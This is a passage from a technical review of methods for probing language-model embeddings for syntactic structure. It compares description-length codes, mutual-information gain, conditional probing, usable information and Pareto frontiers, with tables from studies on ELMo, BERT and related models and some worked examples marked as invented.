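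| Layer | Accuracy: tags | Accuracy: control | Variational: tags | Variational: control | Online: tags | Online: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags take far more bits to send. Voita and Titov tried ten probes of different depths and widths. At layer 0, eight of the ten were more accurate on the random tags, but both codes were shorter for the real tags with every probe.

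They describe accuracy as wrong in those eight settings, which is a little too harsh. Layer 0 identifies the word, and the word fully determines its random tag, whereas the real tag of a word like *can* depends on the sentence. A probe should therefore be able to reach higher accuracy on the random tags. It does this by learning the tag of each word type separately, and code length includes the bits needed to learn those tags, which accuracy leaves out.

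The pruned probes show the same pattern. Each started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and the table lists how many inputs and how many units in each hidden layer remained after pruning.

| Layer | Real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406–33–49 | 427–214–137 |
| 1 | 664–55–35 | 824–272–260 |
| 2 | 750–75–41 | 815–308–481 |

Hewitt and Liang had to find a small enough hidden layer by hand. Here, hidden layers that began with 1,000 units shrank to a few dozen during training on the real tags.

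Code length also distinguishes ELMo's layers more clearly than accuracy does. With one random seed, accuracy was higher at layer 1 than at layer 2 (97.48 to 97.31), and with another it was higher at layer 2 (97.48 to 97.38). The code for the real tags was shorter at layer 1 for every seed. Selectivity was higher at layer 2, largely because individual words are harder to recognise there. That difficulty doesn't shorten the code for the real tags, which doesn't involve the control task.

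Voita and Titov conclude that MDL needs no search for probe settings. Their results support this well for the real tags, where the online code at layer 1 stayed between 87 and 96 kilobits across all ten probes. For the random tags, however, it ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits, and narrow probes gave the longest codes. The real tags had the shorter code with every probe, but the size of the gap depended on the probe.

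A high compression ratio alone doesn't rule out memorization either. A uniform code for the 950,028 training words would take about 5,200 kilobits, so even the random tags at layer 1 compress about elevenfold. This happens because words recur, and the bits needed to learn each word's tag are spread over all its occurrences. The code length of a real task should therefore be compared with that of a control task or an untrained network, just as accuracy should.

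### Trained and random ELMo

In their other comparison, Voita and Titov keep ELMo's trained word vectors and replace the layers above them with random matrices. For one of the seven tasks, the probe receives two linked words from a dependency tree and has to choose their relation, such as subject or object, from 49 possibilities.

| Vectors | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
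| ELMo layer 0 | 80.9 | 158 | 175 |
| Random layer 1 | 90.3 | 103 | 106 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 94.0 | 80 | 74 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 92.8 | 94 | 82 |

At layer 1 the accuracies are less than four points apart, but the random network's online code is 43% longer than the trained network's. Voita and Titov add that using context helps the random network less than half as much as the trained one. That is true of compression ratios, which rise from 6.4 at layer 0 to 10.5 for the random network and 15.1 for the trained one. In bits, however, the random network saves 69 kilobits over layer 0 and the trained one saves 101, so random context provides about two thirds of the saving. Because ratios exaggerate differences between codes that are already short, it is safer to report the bits as well.

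The pruned probes for this task were about the same size for the trained and random networks. At layer 1, their two hidden layers kept 38 and 85 units with trained vectors and 40 and 98 with random ones, and at layer 2 the random network's probe was smaller. Probe size clearly separated real tags from random ones, but here it would not have separated a trained network from an untrained one. The two codes can also give opposite results. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code at layer 2 was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits), while the online code was shorter for the trained one (55 against 65).

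### Whether large datasets need it

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, attribute the small gap in accuracy between trained and random networks to the test sets. In the Penn Treebank version of the relation-naming task, a probe can answer 62% of the test examples from memory, because the same pair of words occurs in the training data with only one label. With those examples removed, a linear probe scored 78.6% on BERT and 33.6% on a BERT with random weights, so accuracy showed the difference without a measure of code length.

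The same filtering worked much less well on the task closest to a structural probe's, deciding whether two words are linked at all. The linear probe scored 64.5% on BERT and 63.1% on random BERT, and a neural probe scored 86.7% and 80.1%. The linear probe was badly suited to this task because it received the average of the two word vectors. It could therefore only add up a score for each word, whereas a structural probe can compare the two words.

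Ray Choudhury and Kalra also question the theory. For a simple model with *p* parameters and *n* examples, a standard approximation gives the model a description length of (*p*/2) log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. This depends only on the size of the probe and the dataset, so it would be the same for trained and random vectors. But the approximation assumes far more examples per parameter than these datasets have. A probe that predicts 49 relations from BERT-base's 768-dimensional vectors has about 37,600 weights, which would take roughly 330 kilobits under the formula for the 203,919 training links. The whole online code for ELMo on that dataset, including the labels, was 74 kilobits. Even if the model's description length were the same for the trained and random networks, the labels would still take a different number of bits. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say they don't intend a general criticism of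 MDL probes.

### Turning predicted distances into probabilities

None of these experiments applies directly to a structural probe. Both codes need a probability for the correct label, but a structural probe outputs a distance and is trained on the absolute error. When Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues probed pruned language models in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021), they measured code lengths for phrase labels but used UUAS for the structural probe, noting that MDL "cannot be applied directly" to predicted tree distances. Applying it indirectly requires a rule that turns the distances into probabilities.

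The smallest change is a Laplace error model, which makes a true distance less likely the further it lies from the prediction. In a sentence of *n* words, the possible tree distances run from 1 to *n* − 1, and a predicted distance $\hat d$ gives the true distance *d* the probability

$$p(d\mid\hat d)=\frac{e^{-|d-\hat d|/b}}{\sum_{d'=1}^{n-1}e^{-|d'-\hat d|/b}},$$

where *b* sets how much error to expect. In *The small cat chased mice*, the invented probe from the start of the report put *the* and *cat* at 1.2 when the truth was 1, which costs 0.87 bits with *b* = 1. It put *the* and *small* at 0.9 when the truth was 2, which costs 2.08 bits.

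This model fits the probe's training loss well, but adding the code lengths pair by pair counts the same information many times. The sentence has ten pairs of words, and each distance is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so a uniform code would take 2 bits per pair, or 20 bits. But four links determine all ten distances. Of the 1,048,576 ways to fill in the table of distances, only 125 describe a tree, and a uniform choice among 125 takes 6.97 bits. The excess grows with sentence length, since a twenty-word sentence has 190 pairs and only 19 links. One misplaced link would also lengthen the code for every pair whose path runs through it.

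Another option is a softmax over candidate heads. For each word, the probe gives every other word a probability proportional to $e^{-\hat d}$, and Alice uses these probabilities to encode the correct head. With the invented distances, encoding *chased* as the head takes 0.75 bits for *mice* and 1.75 bits for *cat*. This avoids the 190 pairs but penalizes the probe for not identifying heads, which it wasn't trained to do. A perfect distance probe puts *the*, *small* and *chased* all at distance 1 from *cat*, so it can't give the true head more than a third of the probability. The choices are also independent, so some of the probability goes to sets of heads that form loops. The root of the sentence also needs an extra option.

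The cleanest conversion gives a probability to the whole tree:

$$p(T)=\frac{\exp\big(-\sum_{(i,j)\in T}\hat d_{ij}/b\big)}{\sum_{T'}\exp\big(-\sum_{(i,j)\in T'}\hat d_{ij}/b\big)}.$$

Trees with shorter links are more probable, and the most probable is the minimum spanning tree that the probe already uses. The denominator sums over every possible tree, and a twenty-word sentence has about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> of them, but Kirchhoff's matrix-tree theorem gives the sum as a single determinant. The matrix has one row and one column per word. Each diagonal entry is the sum of $e^{-\hat d/b}$ over all pairs that include that word, and each off-diagonal entry is $-e^{-\hat d/b}$ for that pair of words. The denominator is the determinant of this matrix after deleting one row and the matching column.

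For the invented distances with *b* = 1, the correct tree has a probability of 0.061 and takes 4.04 bits to encode, compared with 6.97 under the uniform code. If the predicted distance is just the number of steps between two words in the sentence, the same formula encodes the correct tree in 4.33 bits. Nearly all of the saving therefore comes from the fact that links tend to be short. A tree code should be compared with a code based on word positions as well as with the uniform one.

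The code length of a tree, in nats, is the total predicted length of its links divided by *b*, plus the logarithm of the denominator. This is a smoothed version of the parser loss that Hall Maudslay and colleagues used, which subtracts the length of the single best tree instead of averaging over all trees. It has the same limitation, because the probe can achieve a short code without matching the longer distances.

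The online code works with the original probe because Alice and Bob can use any training procedure that both can repeat. They can fit *B* to the distances with the usual absolute error, fit *b* on the sentences already sent, and use the tree formula only to compute the code length of the next portion. The variational code is less convenient because nearly half the entries of a full-rank *B* only describe a rotation, which doesn't affect any distance, and a code that encodes each entry separately would spend bits on them.

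Another starting point is a probe that already outputs probabilities, such as the one *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) applies to the small language model Pythia-70m. The probe takes the representations of two words and gives probabilities to three parsing moves: link them in one direction, link them in the other, or go on to the next word. Adding up the negative log probabilities of the correct moves would give a code length for the tree, but the probe is a neural network and doesn't test whether distances between representations match distances in the tree.

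### Ten sentences sent online

The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Alice has the trees for ten five-word sentences. The uniform code uses 6.97 bits per sentence, or 69.7 bits for all ten.

| Sentences | Probe trained on | Bits per tree | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | nothing (uniform code) | 6.97 | 13.9 |
| 3–5 | sentences 1–2 | 4 | 12.0 |
| 6–10 | sentences 1–5 | 2 | 10.0 |
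| All | | | 35.9 |

The online code takes 35.9 bits, a compression of 1.9. If a probe trained on all ten sentences could encode their labels at 2 bits per sentence, the labels would account for 20 bits and the model for the other 15.9.

The result depends on where the portions end. If Alice sent the first five sentences uniformly and the other five at 2 bits each, the total would be 44.8 bits, even with the same embeddings and probe. Comparisons between models therefore need identical portions, and the sentences should be in the same order. On the Penn Treebank's 39,832 training sentences, Voita and Titov's schedule would begin with a portion of 40 sentences and end with one of about 20,000. A probe trained on the first half of the treebank would then encode the second half, so the total would depend heavily on how well the probe performs with plentiful data.

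### Where researchers have used it

No one appears to have published a description length for a tree-distance probe. Recent structural-probe work still uses the older measures. Vigneaux and colleagues score their probes by the share of links recovered, and Chen and Chin fit theirs with the absolute-error loss.

The method has spread well beyond ELMo for labels. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) compared BERT, ELECTRA and XLNet layer by layer on five tasks, including naming dependency relations. ELECTRA compressed the labels best. Compared with BERT, linguistic information was mostly in deeper layers in ELECTRA and in earlier layers in XLNet. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) used the online code for features of speech sounds and reported compression to compare languages with different sound inventories. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained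 Language Model Representations* (2025) used it for gender information. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applied MDL probes to explanations of what language models do.

*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combined the online code with control tasks on Chronos, a time-series model. By its standard, a selective probe should compress the real labels but do no better than the uniform code on the control. That would be too strict for a control built from word types, because a probe can learn the rule that assigns its labels. Probes on ELMo's vectors compressed such labels about elevenfold. For such a control, selectivity should be judged by how many more bits the control takes than the real task.

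Code length doesn't always distinguish models better than accuracy does. Nikoulina and colleagues pruned a translation model by different amounts and measured the code length of phrase labels for each version. Code lengths were indistinguishable among versions with translation losses between 1.9 and 2.5, while the ordinary score failed to distinguish versions over a narrower range.

### How much data the code covers

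Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo and found that the amount of labelled data can change which layer has the shortest code. With 461 examples, layer 0 had the shortest code, 12% shorter than layer 1's. With 474,838 examples, layer 0's code was 76% longer than layer 1's. Layer 0's context-free vectors are easy to learn from with few examples, but they can't distinguish the uses of an ambiguous word, however many examples the probe is trained on.

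A code also keeps growing with the dataset whenever the embeddings don't fully determine the labels. Whitney and colleagues therefore propose surplus description length, which sets a target loss ε and counts only the loss above it:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\big[L(i)-\varepsilon\big]_+,$$

where *L*(*i*) is the expected loss after *i* examples and the bracket is zero once the loss falls below the target. After that point, more data changes nothing. If the probe never reaches the target, the method reports a lower bound instead of a winner. With 461 examples, no layer reached the target of 0.1, so the early lead of layer 0 would not have counted. With the full set, layer 1 had a surplus of 2,765 and layer 2 of 7,070, while layer 0 had passed 40,000 and still hadn't reached the target.

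Surplus description length would suit structural probes, because small treebanks are common outside English. The target loss could be that of a good parser on the same sentences. The result would still depend on the choice of probe, as Whitney and colleagues acknowledge.

### Letting the data choose the probe

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, make the choice of probe part of the measurement. Their score is the Bayesian evidence, the probability that a family of probes gives to all the labels, averaged over the weights that the prior allows:

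$$p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})=\int p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x},\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

A family too simple to fit the labels gets low evidence. So does a very flexible family, because it spreads its probability over many labellings that didn't occur.

Immer and colleagues describe MDL as equivalent to the evidence for a probabilistic model. The negative base-2 logarithm of the evidence is the length the online code would have if every portion held a single label and the probe averaged over all its possible weights instead of settling on one set. The variational code can't be shorter than this, and it is longer by however much β differs from the ideal distribution over weights.

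For each kind of embedding, they choose the probe family (linear, or neural with one or two hidden layers) and the strength of weight decay that give the highest evidence. They tested 28 tasks. In labeling dependency relations, BERT beat context-free fastText vectors in all six languages, and the best probe for either was usually neural. fastText did better on some tasks that depend on word endings, such as tense. Linear probes could also overfit. On German part-of-speech tags, weak regularization led to a gap between training and test loss.

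They found that random vectors never outperformed pretrained ones, but this baseline is easy to beat. They either drew a new random vector for every token, which carries no information, or gave each word type its own random vector, which carries only the word's identity. Neither kind of vector contains context, so they can't substitute for the untrained network that did so well in Zhang and Bowman's experiments.

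To compare families fairly, Alice also has to tell Bob which prior she picked. Naming one of three architectures and a weight-decay setting takes a few bits. But in one experiment, Immer and colleagues gave every weight its own regularization strength, chosen to maximise the evidence. Bob would need thousands of extra numbers to decode that message, so the resulting score is too favourable to count as a code length.

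Picking the best family for each model helps show which embeddings are most useful. But Hewitt and Manning asked whether one linear map reproduces the tree distances, and a comparison in which BERT gets a neural probe can't answer that. For a structural probe, the family should stay fixed and only the rank should vary. The rank could then be chosen by the evidence, without any held-out sentences, since each extra row of *B* has to save more bits on the trees than it takes to encode.

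Description length is still a single number. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that Immer and colleagues' approach gives the amount of inductive bias in a representation but can't test competing explanations of where it comes from. A short code for trees is ambiguous in the same way, because embeddings that cleanly encoded word classes and positions would shorten the code even if they contained no tree.

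## Estimating how much syntactic information the embeddings add

Description length counts the bits needed to learn the probe as well as the bits needed to send the labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* instead treats probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a word's embedding and its label, which is the number of bits by which knowing the embedding reduces uncertainty about the label. This measure does not include the bits needed to learn the probe.

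### From a probe's loss to a bound

Write $T$ for the label and $R$ for the embedding. Their mutual information is

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label of a randomly chosen word and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty left after seeing its embedding. For part-of-speech tags in the English treebank, $H(T)$ is 3.61 bits. Nobody can compute $H(T\mid R)$ exactly, because it depends on the true probability $p$ of each label. A probe supplies an estimate $q$ of that probability, and its cross-entropy loss is

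$$H_q(T\mid R)=H(T\mid R)+\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The loss is therefore at least as large as the true remaining uncertainty, so $H(T)$ minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. With multilingual BERT, the best English probe had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the embeddings contain at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tag.

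A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound. The paper concludes that an experimenter should always use the best-performing probe available, however complex it is.

### The sentence already contains the tree

Applying a function to data can lose information about another variable but never add any (the data processing inequality). BERT computes its embeddings from the sentence alone, so they can't contain more information about the syntax tree than the sentence does.

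BERT's embeddings also contain no less syntactic information than the bare sentence, provided that no two sentences produce the same embeddings. The paper treats this as a mild assumption, since there are countably many sentences and a continuous space of vectors. The embeddings and the sentence then contain the same amount of syntactic information.

This makes Hewitt and Liang's argument about lossless encodings precise, and it makes the question of whether BERT encodes syntax trivial. The embeddings from an untrained network with random weights would also contain all the syntactic information in a sentence, if different sentences get different embeddings. So would a unique serial number for each sentence, an example from *Conditional probing* by Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021).

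These encodings differ in how easily a probe can extract the information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* accepts this and recommends that researchers define ease of extraction rigorously, but it doesn't attempt a definition.

### Control functions and gain

The paper's own baseline is a control function, which deliberately removes part of the information in an embedding. The experiments used control functions that keep only the word's identity. One replaces the contextual embedding with the word's fastText vector, and the other with a one-hot vector, which has a separate coordinate for each word type. The gain is the information that this step removes:

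$$\mathcal{G}=I(T;R)-I(T;c(R))=H(T\mid c(R))-H(T\mid R).$$

With a perfect probe, the gain would be the number of bits of syntactic information that the rest of the sentence adds beyond the word itself. The experimenter estimates it by training one probe on the contextual embeddings and another on the control vectors, then subtracting the first probe's loss from the second's.

The paper made these estimates for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. For each estimate, it trained 50 neural networks with randomly chosen settings and kept the best. The labels were part-of-speech tags and the grammatical relation between a word and its head. The table gives the bits of uncertainty about the label left per word in five of the languages.

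| Language | Tags: BERT | Tags: fastText | Gain | Relations: BERT | Relations: fastText | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Urdu | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 |

For tags, BERT had a positive gain over fastText in only five of the eleven languages. For relations, the gain was positive in all eleven, but the largest, in English, was 12% of the total entropy. The paper concludes that BERT doesn't seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline.

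Dividing by the total entropy makes the English result look smaller than it is, because most of that entropy disappears once the probe is given the two words. BERT removes more than half of the 1.00 bit that fastText leaves.

The negative gains are impossible in theory, since removing information can't improve prediction. The paper attributes them to probes that couldn't learn the best function from a limited treebank. Apart from sampling error, the Turkish probe on BERT must have missed at least 0.13 bits per word that the embeddings contained. So even fifty attempts with a powerful probe didn't reach the mutual information, and the estimate depends on the type of probe and the size of the treebank, as accuracy does.

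### Powerful probes or selective ones

Hewitt and Liang distinguish between a probe that succeeds because the embeddings encode structure and one that has merely learned the task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* calls this a false dichotomy, because a probe can predict a label from an embedding only if the embedding contains information about that label. The paper also objects that control tasks don't resemble language. A control task gives *love* the same tag everywhere, although the word can be a noun or a verb, so the ideal solution is a lookup table with no trained parameters.

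Hewitt and Liang found that neural probes often mislabeled names like *Systems* as plural proper nouns, and took this as a sign that less selective probes can misrepresent what a model encodes. The other paper argues that neural probes misrepresent the model less often because they are more accurate overall.

Hewitt and colleagues answer with an analogy from cryptography. An encrypted document and its plain text have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but the plain text is much more useful. They conclude that estimating mutual information isn't the goal of probing.

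This seems right for structural probes, which test how the embeddings are arranged. Even *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* acknowledges that a perfect probe gives insights into language, not into the embeddings.

The dispute has since spread to causal abstraction, a method of searching a network for the variables of a hypothesised algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) found that sufficiently complex maps could align these variables almost perfectly with every network it tested, including networks that couldn't do the task.

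Simple maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features* (2026), some linear maps linked causally unrelated features, so that the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control the number of the verb. Pure rotations, which are more restricted, failed to recover meaningful variables in tasks that needed a more expressive map.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that, among ordinary probes on recent language models, linear probes were more selective than neural ones. Neural probes extracted more information about a token's dictionary form, but the paper suggests that some of this gain came from memorization. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) still describes the preference for simple probes as disputed.

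### Do selectivity and gain choose the same probes?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) tried to reconcile the two sides in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*. They rewrote a probe's loss as

$$H_q(T\mid R)=H(T)-I(T;R)+\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

A low loss can come from informative embeddings or from a probe that fits the true probabilities closely. Zhu and Rudzicz argue that this supports Hewitt and Liang's distinction between what the embeddings encode and what the probe learns.

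Zhu and Rudzicz then compared selectivity, measured in cross-entropy instead of accuracy, with gain. Each criterion's error is the difference between two KL terms, one for the real task and one for the control. They showed that the errors differ only by irrelevant terms when the randomization is perfect, which requires the control labels to be independent of the embeddings. The proof therefore doesn't cover Hewitt and Liang's control task, the one people actually use, because its labels depend on the word type, which the embeddings reveal.

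Zhu and Rudzicz also trained part-of-speech probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 different settings. They write that selectivity and gain "highly agree with each other", but the rank correlations between the two were only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation.

In their defence, they note that the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion agree no better, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.18. All of these measures therefore seem unreliable for ranking individual probes. But both criteria favoured a small amount of weight decay and, on BERT, a hidden layer of 40 to 80 units over no hidden layer.

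### Information that a limited probe can use

Ease of extraction needs a definition that depends on the probe. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) provide one in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors and measure only what those predictors can extract:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T)=H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R).$$

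Usable information is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach without the embedding, minus the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach with it. The family has to include predictors that ignore the embedding, so usable information is never negative. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

When probes are restricted to a particular family, the data processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. For example, decrypting a message lets a simple model predict its topic. Similarly, a trained network can make grammatical structure available to a linear probe, even though the words already contained all the information about that structure.

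Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that, for typical simple families, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. They also warn that a family can be too complex, which leads to overfitting, or too simple to capture the relationship.

Researchers have since used this approach outside syntax. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies it to comparing representations. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) found that a linear probe on the last layer of a motion generator predicted the balance of the finished motion better than the model's own intermediate estimate did. The estimate can't contain any information that the layer and the noisy input lack, so Shannon's mutual information couldn't separate the two representations,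 and the paper measured usable information instead.

Choosing $\mathcal{V}$ amounts to stating a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. Hewitt and colleagues give the structural probe as an example, since its family contains only squared distances after a linear map. Xu and colleagues show that when predictors can choose only the centre of a Laplace distribution of fixed width, the lowest loss without any input equals the average absolute error of the best guess, plus a constant. The structural probe is also trained to minimise absolute error, so the reduction in error measures usable information about distances.

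In *The small cat chased mice*, the best single guess for all ten tree distances is 2, which gives a total absolute error of 6. The invented probe from the start of the report has a total error of 2.4. The difference averages 0.36 nats per pair, or 0.52 bits. But guessing that each tree distance equals the number of steps between the two words in the sentence gives a total error of 4, so the probe's advantage over word order is 0.23 bits per pair. As with code lengths for pairs, adding these bits up over a sentence would count the same information several times.

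### What a layer adds to the word itself

Gain compares two probes trained separately, one on the embedding and one on the baseline. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this penalizes a layer for discarding information that the baseline has. A layer might, for example, encode parts of speech only for words whose tag isn't obvious from the word itself. Few words are that ambiguous, so a probe on this layer would do worse than one on plain word vectors, even though the layer contains the information those vectors lack.

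Their solution, conditional probing, gives both probes the baseline. One probe receives the baseline vector joined to the layer's vector. The other receives the baseline joined to a vector of zeros. The difference between their losses estimates

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid B,R),$$

where $B$ now stands for the baseline, not the structural probe's matrix.

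The following figures for choosing each word's head in *The small cat chased mice* are invented. Each word has five options, the other four words or no head, so a uniform guess takes 2.32 bits. The other columns give the bits each probe needs for the correct answer. One bit means the probe gave that answer a probability of one half, and two bits mean one quarter.

| Word | Correct head | Uniform guess | Word identity | Layer | Both |
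|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | cat | 2.32 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| small | cat | 2.32 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| cat | chased | 2.32 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| chased | none | 2.32 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| mice | chased | 2.32 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 11.6 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

Word identity and the layer each provide 4.6 bits of usable information, so comparing them separately suggests that the layer adds nothing. Together they provide 6.6 bits, so the layer adds 2 bits under conditional probing. If the sentence fully determines the head of each word, any lossless embedding of the sentence has 11.6 bits of mutual information with the heads, even if the embedding comes from an untrained network.

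Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes to measure what ELMo's two contextual layers add to its context-free layer 0. The table gives the results in bits per word.

| Property | Separate probes: layer 1 | Separate probes: layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Conditional: layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Fine tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency relations | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

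With separate probes, layer 1 is clearly ahead for tags, but conditional probing shrinks its lead to 0.01 or 0.02 bits. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that layer 1 had higher tagging accuracy partly because words are easier to identify there. For relations, layer 1 keeps most of its lead. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information appears to fade in the later layers when measured with separate probes, but the part that the input layer lacks persists much deeper into the network.

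*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) extends the idea by adding a ceiling, which is how well the target can be predicted from the full input. It also chooses the baseline to suit the scientific question, so the baseline doesn't have to be another layer of the model.

That freedom would be useful for structural probes. According to the cue-based explanation, a probe reaches a high UUAS by combining word class with word order, so the baseline could contain exactly those cues. Each word would get one coordinate for its tag and a row of position coordinates, with the *i*-th word having ones in the first *i* and zeros in the rest. The squared distance between two position vectors would equal the number of steps between the words. An experimenter could train one structural probe on these vectors and another on the same vectors concatenated with BERT's embeddings.

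Any improvement over a baseline that uses a word's own tag and position would have to come from other information. That could be the tags of neighbouring words, which an embedding can encode without encoding a tree, so the baseline should include those tags too. Hewitt and colleagues tested tags, relations, named entities and sentiment, but not trees.

### Plotting accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) do not pick a single probe. They argue that choosing by accuracy alone leads back to the trivial result about mutual information. They also argue that choosing by simplicity alone favors one-hot vectors on simple tasks, because a very simple probe can use little more than the word's identity, which those vectors provide most directly.

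Pimentel and colleagues therefore train many probes on each kind of embedding and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier. The hypervolume is the area under that curve, up to a fixed limit on complexity. They advise against reporting the hypervolume alone, since it reduces the trade-off to one number again.

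They measure the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the matrix or by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which can vary continuously. For neural probes, they shuffle the training labels and record how many the probe can memorize. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control, this test shuffles the labels of individual tokens and scores the probe on its training data. A stricter version also shuffles the words, so the probe can't use the structure of real sentences to help it memorize.

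On part-of-speech tagging, with complexity measured by the nuclear norm, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. In Finnish, the hypervolume was 0.90 for fastText and 0.86 for BERT. This is less surprising given that word identity alone predicts many of the labels in these tasks. A lookup table that gives each word its most common training tag scored 86% in English, and a similar table for relations scored 68%.

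Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the tasks were too easy and moved to full dependency parsing. Their probe passes each word's vector through small neural networks, scores every pair of words as head and dependent, and builds the tree from the scores. It has no recurrent layer, so any information about context has to come from the vectors. The table gives hypervolumes, with complexity measured by how well the probe memorizes shuffled labels.

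| Language | One-hot | Random, one per word type | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Marathi | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

BERT now leads in every language except Marathi, whose treebank has only about 3,000 training words. That may be too few for a parser to learn much from any vectors.

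Even on parsing, a harder task, one-hot vectors gave the best results when Pimentel and colleagues used the simplest probes, those with a severely limited nuclear norm. Hewitt and Manning's plot of UUAS against rank is already a curve of this kind, but it compares BERT only with ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues note that it leaves out one-hot vectors, which would show how much of the score at each rank a probe could get from word identity.

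### Bits for whole trees

*Bird's Eye* (Hou and Sachan, 2021) estimates the mutual information between BERT embeddings and entire dependency trees. Hou and Sachan turned each tree into a set of vectors, one per word, by taking random walks along its links. They then trained a small neural network to distinguish matching pairs of BERT and tree vectors from mismatched ones, which gives a lower bound on the mutual information. They scaled the result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the same estimate for random vectors and for the tree vectors.

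BERT scored high on syntax, though its scores declined in the upper layers, and context-free vectors scored lower. But if BERT's layers are lossless, the true mutual information is the same in every layer, so the decline must reflect what the estimating network could extract. In effect, the scores measure the information usable by that network. The estimates also came from the same sentences used for training, so memorization may have raised the scores.

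Hou and Sachan make a fair point against judging embeddings by linear probes alone. A linear model could barely recover the links even from the tree vectors themselves, scoring 0.56 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network with three hidden layers scored 0.98.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) explicitly measure usable information about syntax trees in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*. They argue that a probe should have the same form as the part of the network that would use the information. In a transformer, only attention heads combine information from several words, so their probe is an attention head with newly trained weights. It scores every possible syntactic head for each word and turns the scores into a probability for the whole tree, much like the tree code for distances.

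The comparison without embeddings uses the same kind of probe, trained on word positions alone. The figures therefore measure what the embeddings add beyond word order, averaged per sentence.

| English vectors | Usable by an attention head | Share of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 7 | 28.0 bits | 90% |
| ALBERT, layer 7 | 27.7 bits | 89% |
| RoBERTa, layer 9 | 25.5 bits | 82% |

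The estimated total, 31.2 bits, comes from a stronger neural parser. A better parser would raise that total and lower the percentages. An untrained BERT did much worse than the trained one, including in Basque, Tamil and Turkish, so training makes trees easier for an attention head to extract. Because the comparison is with positions only, some of the bits must come from word identity and word class.

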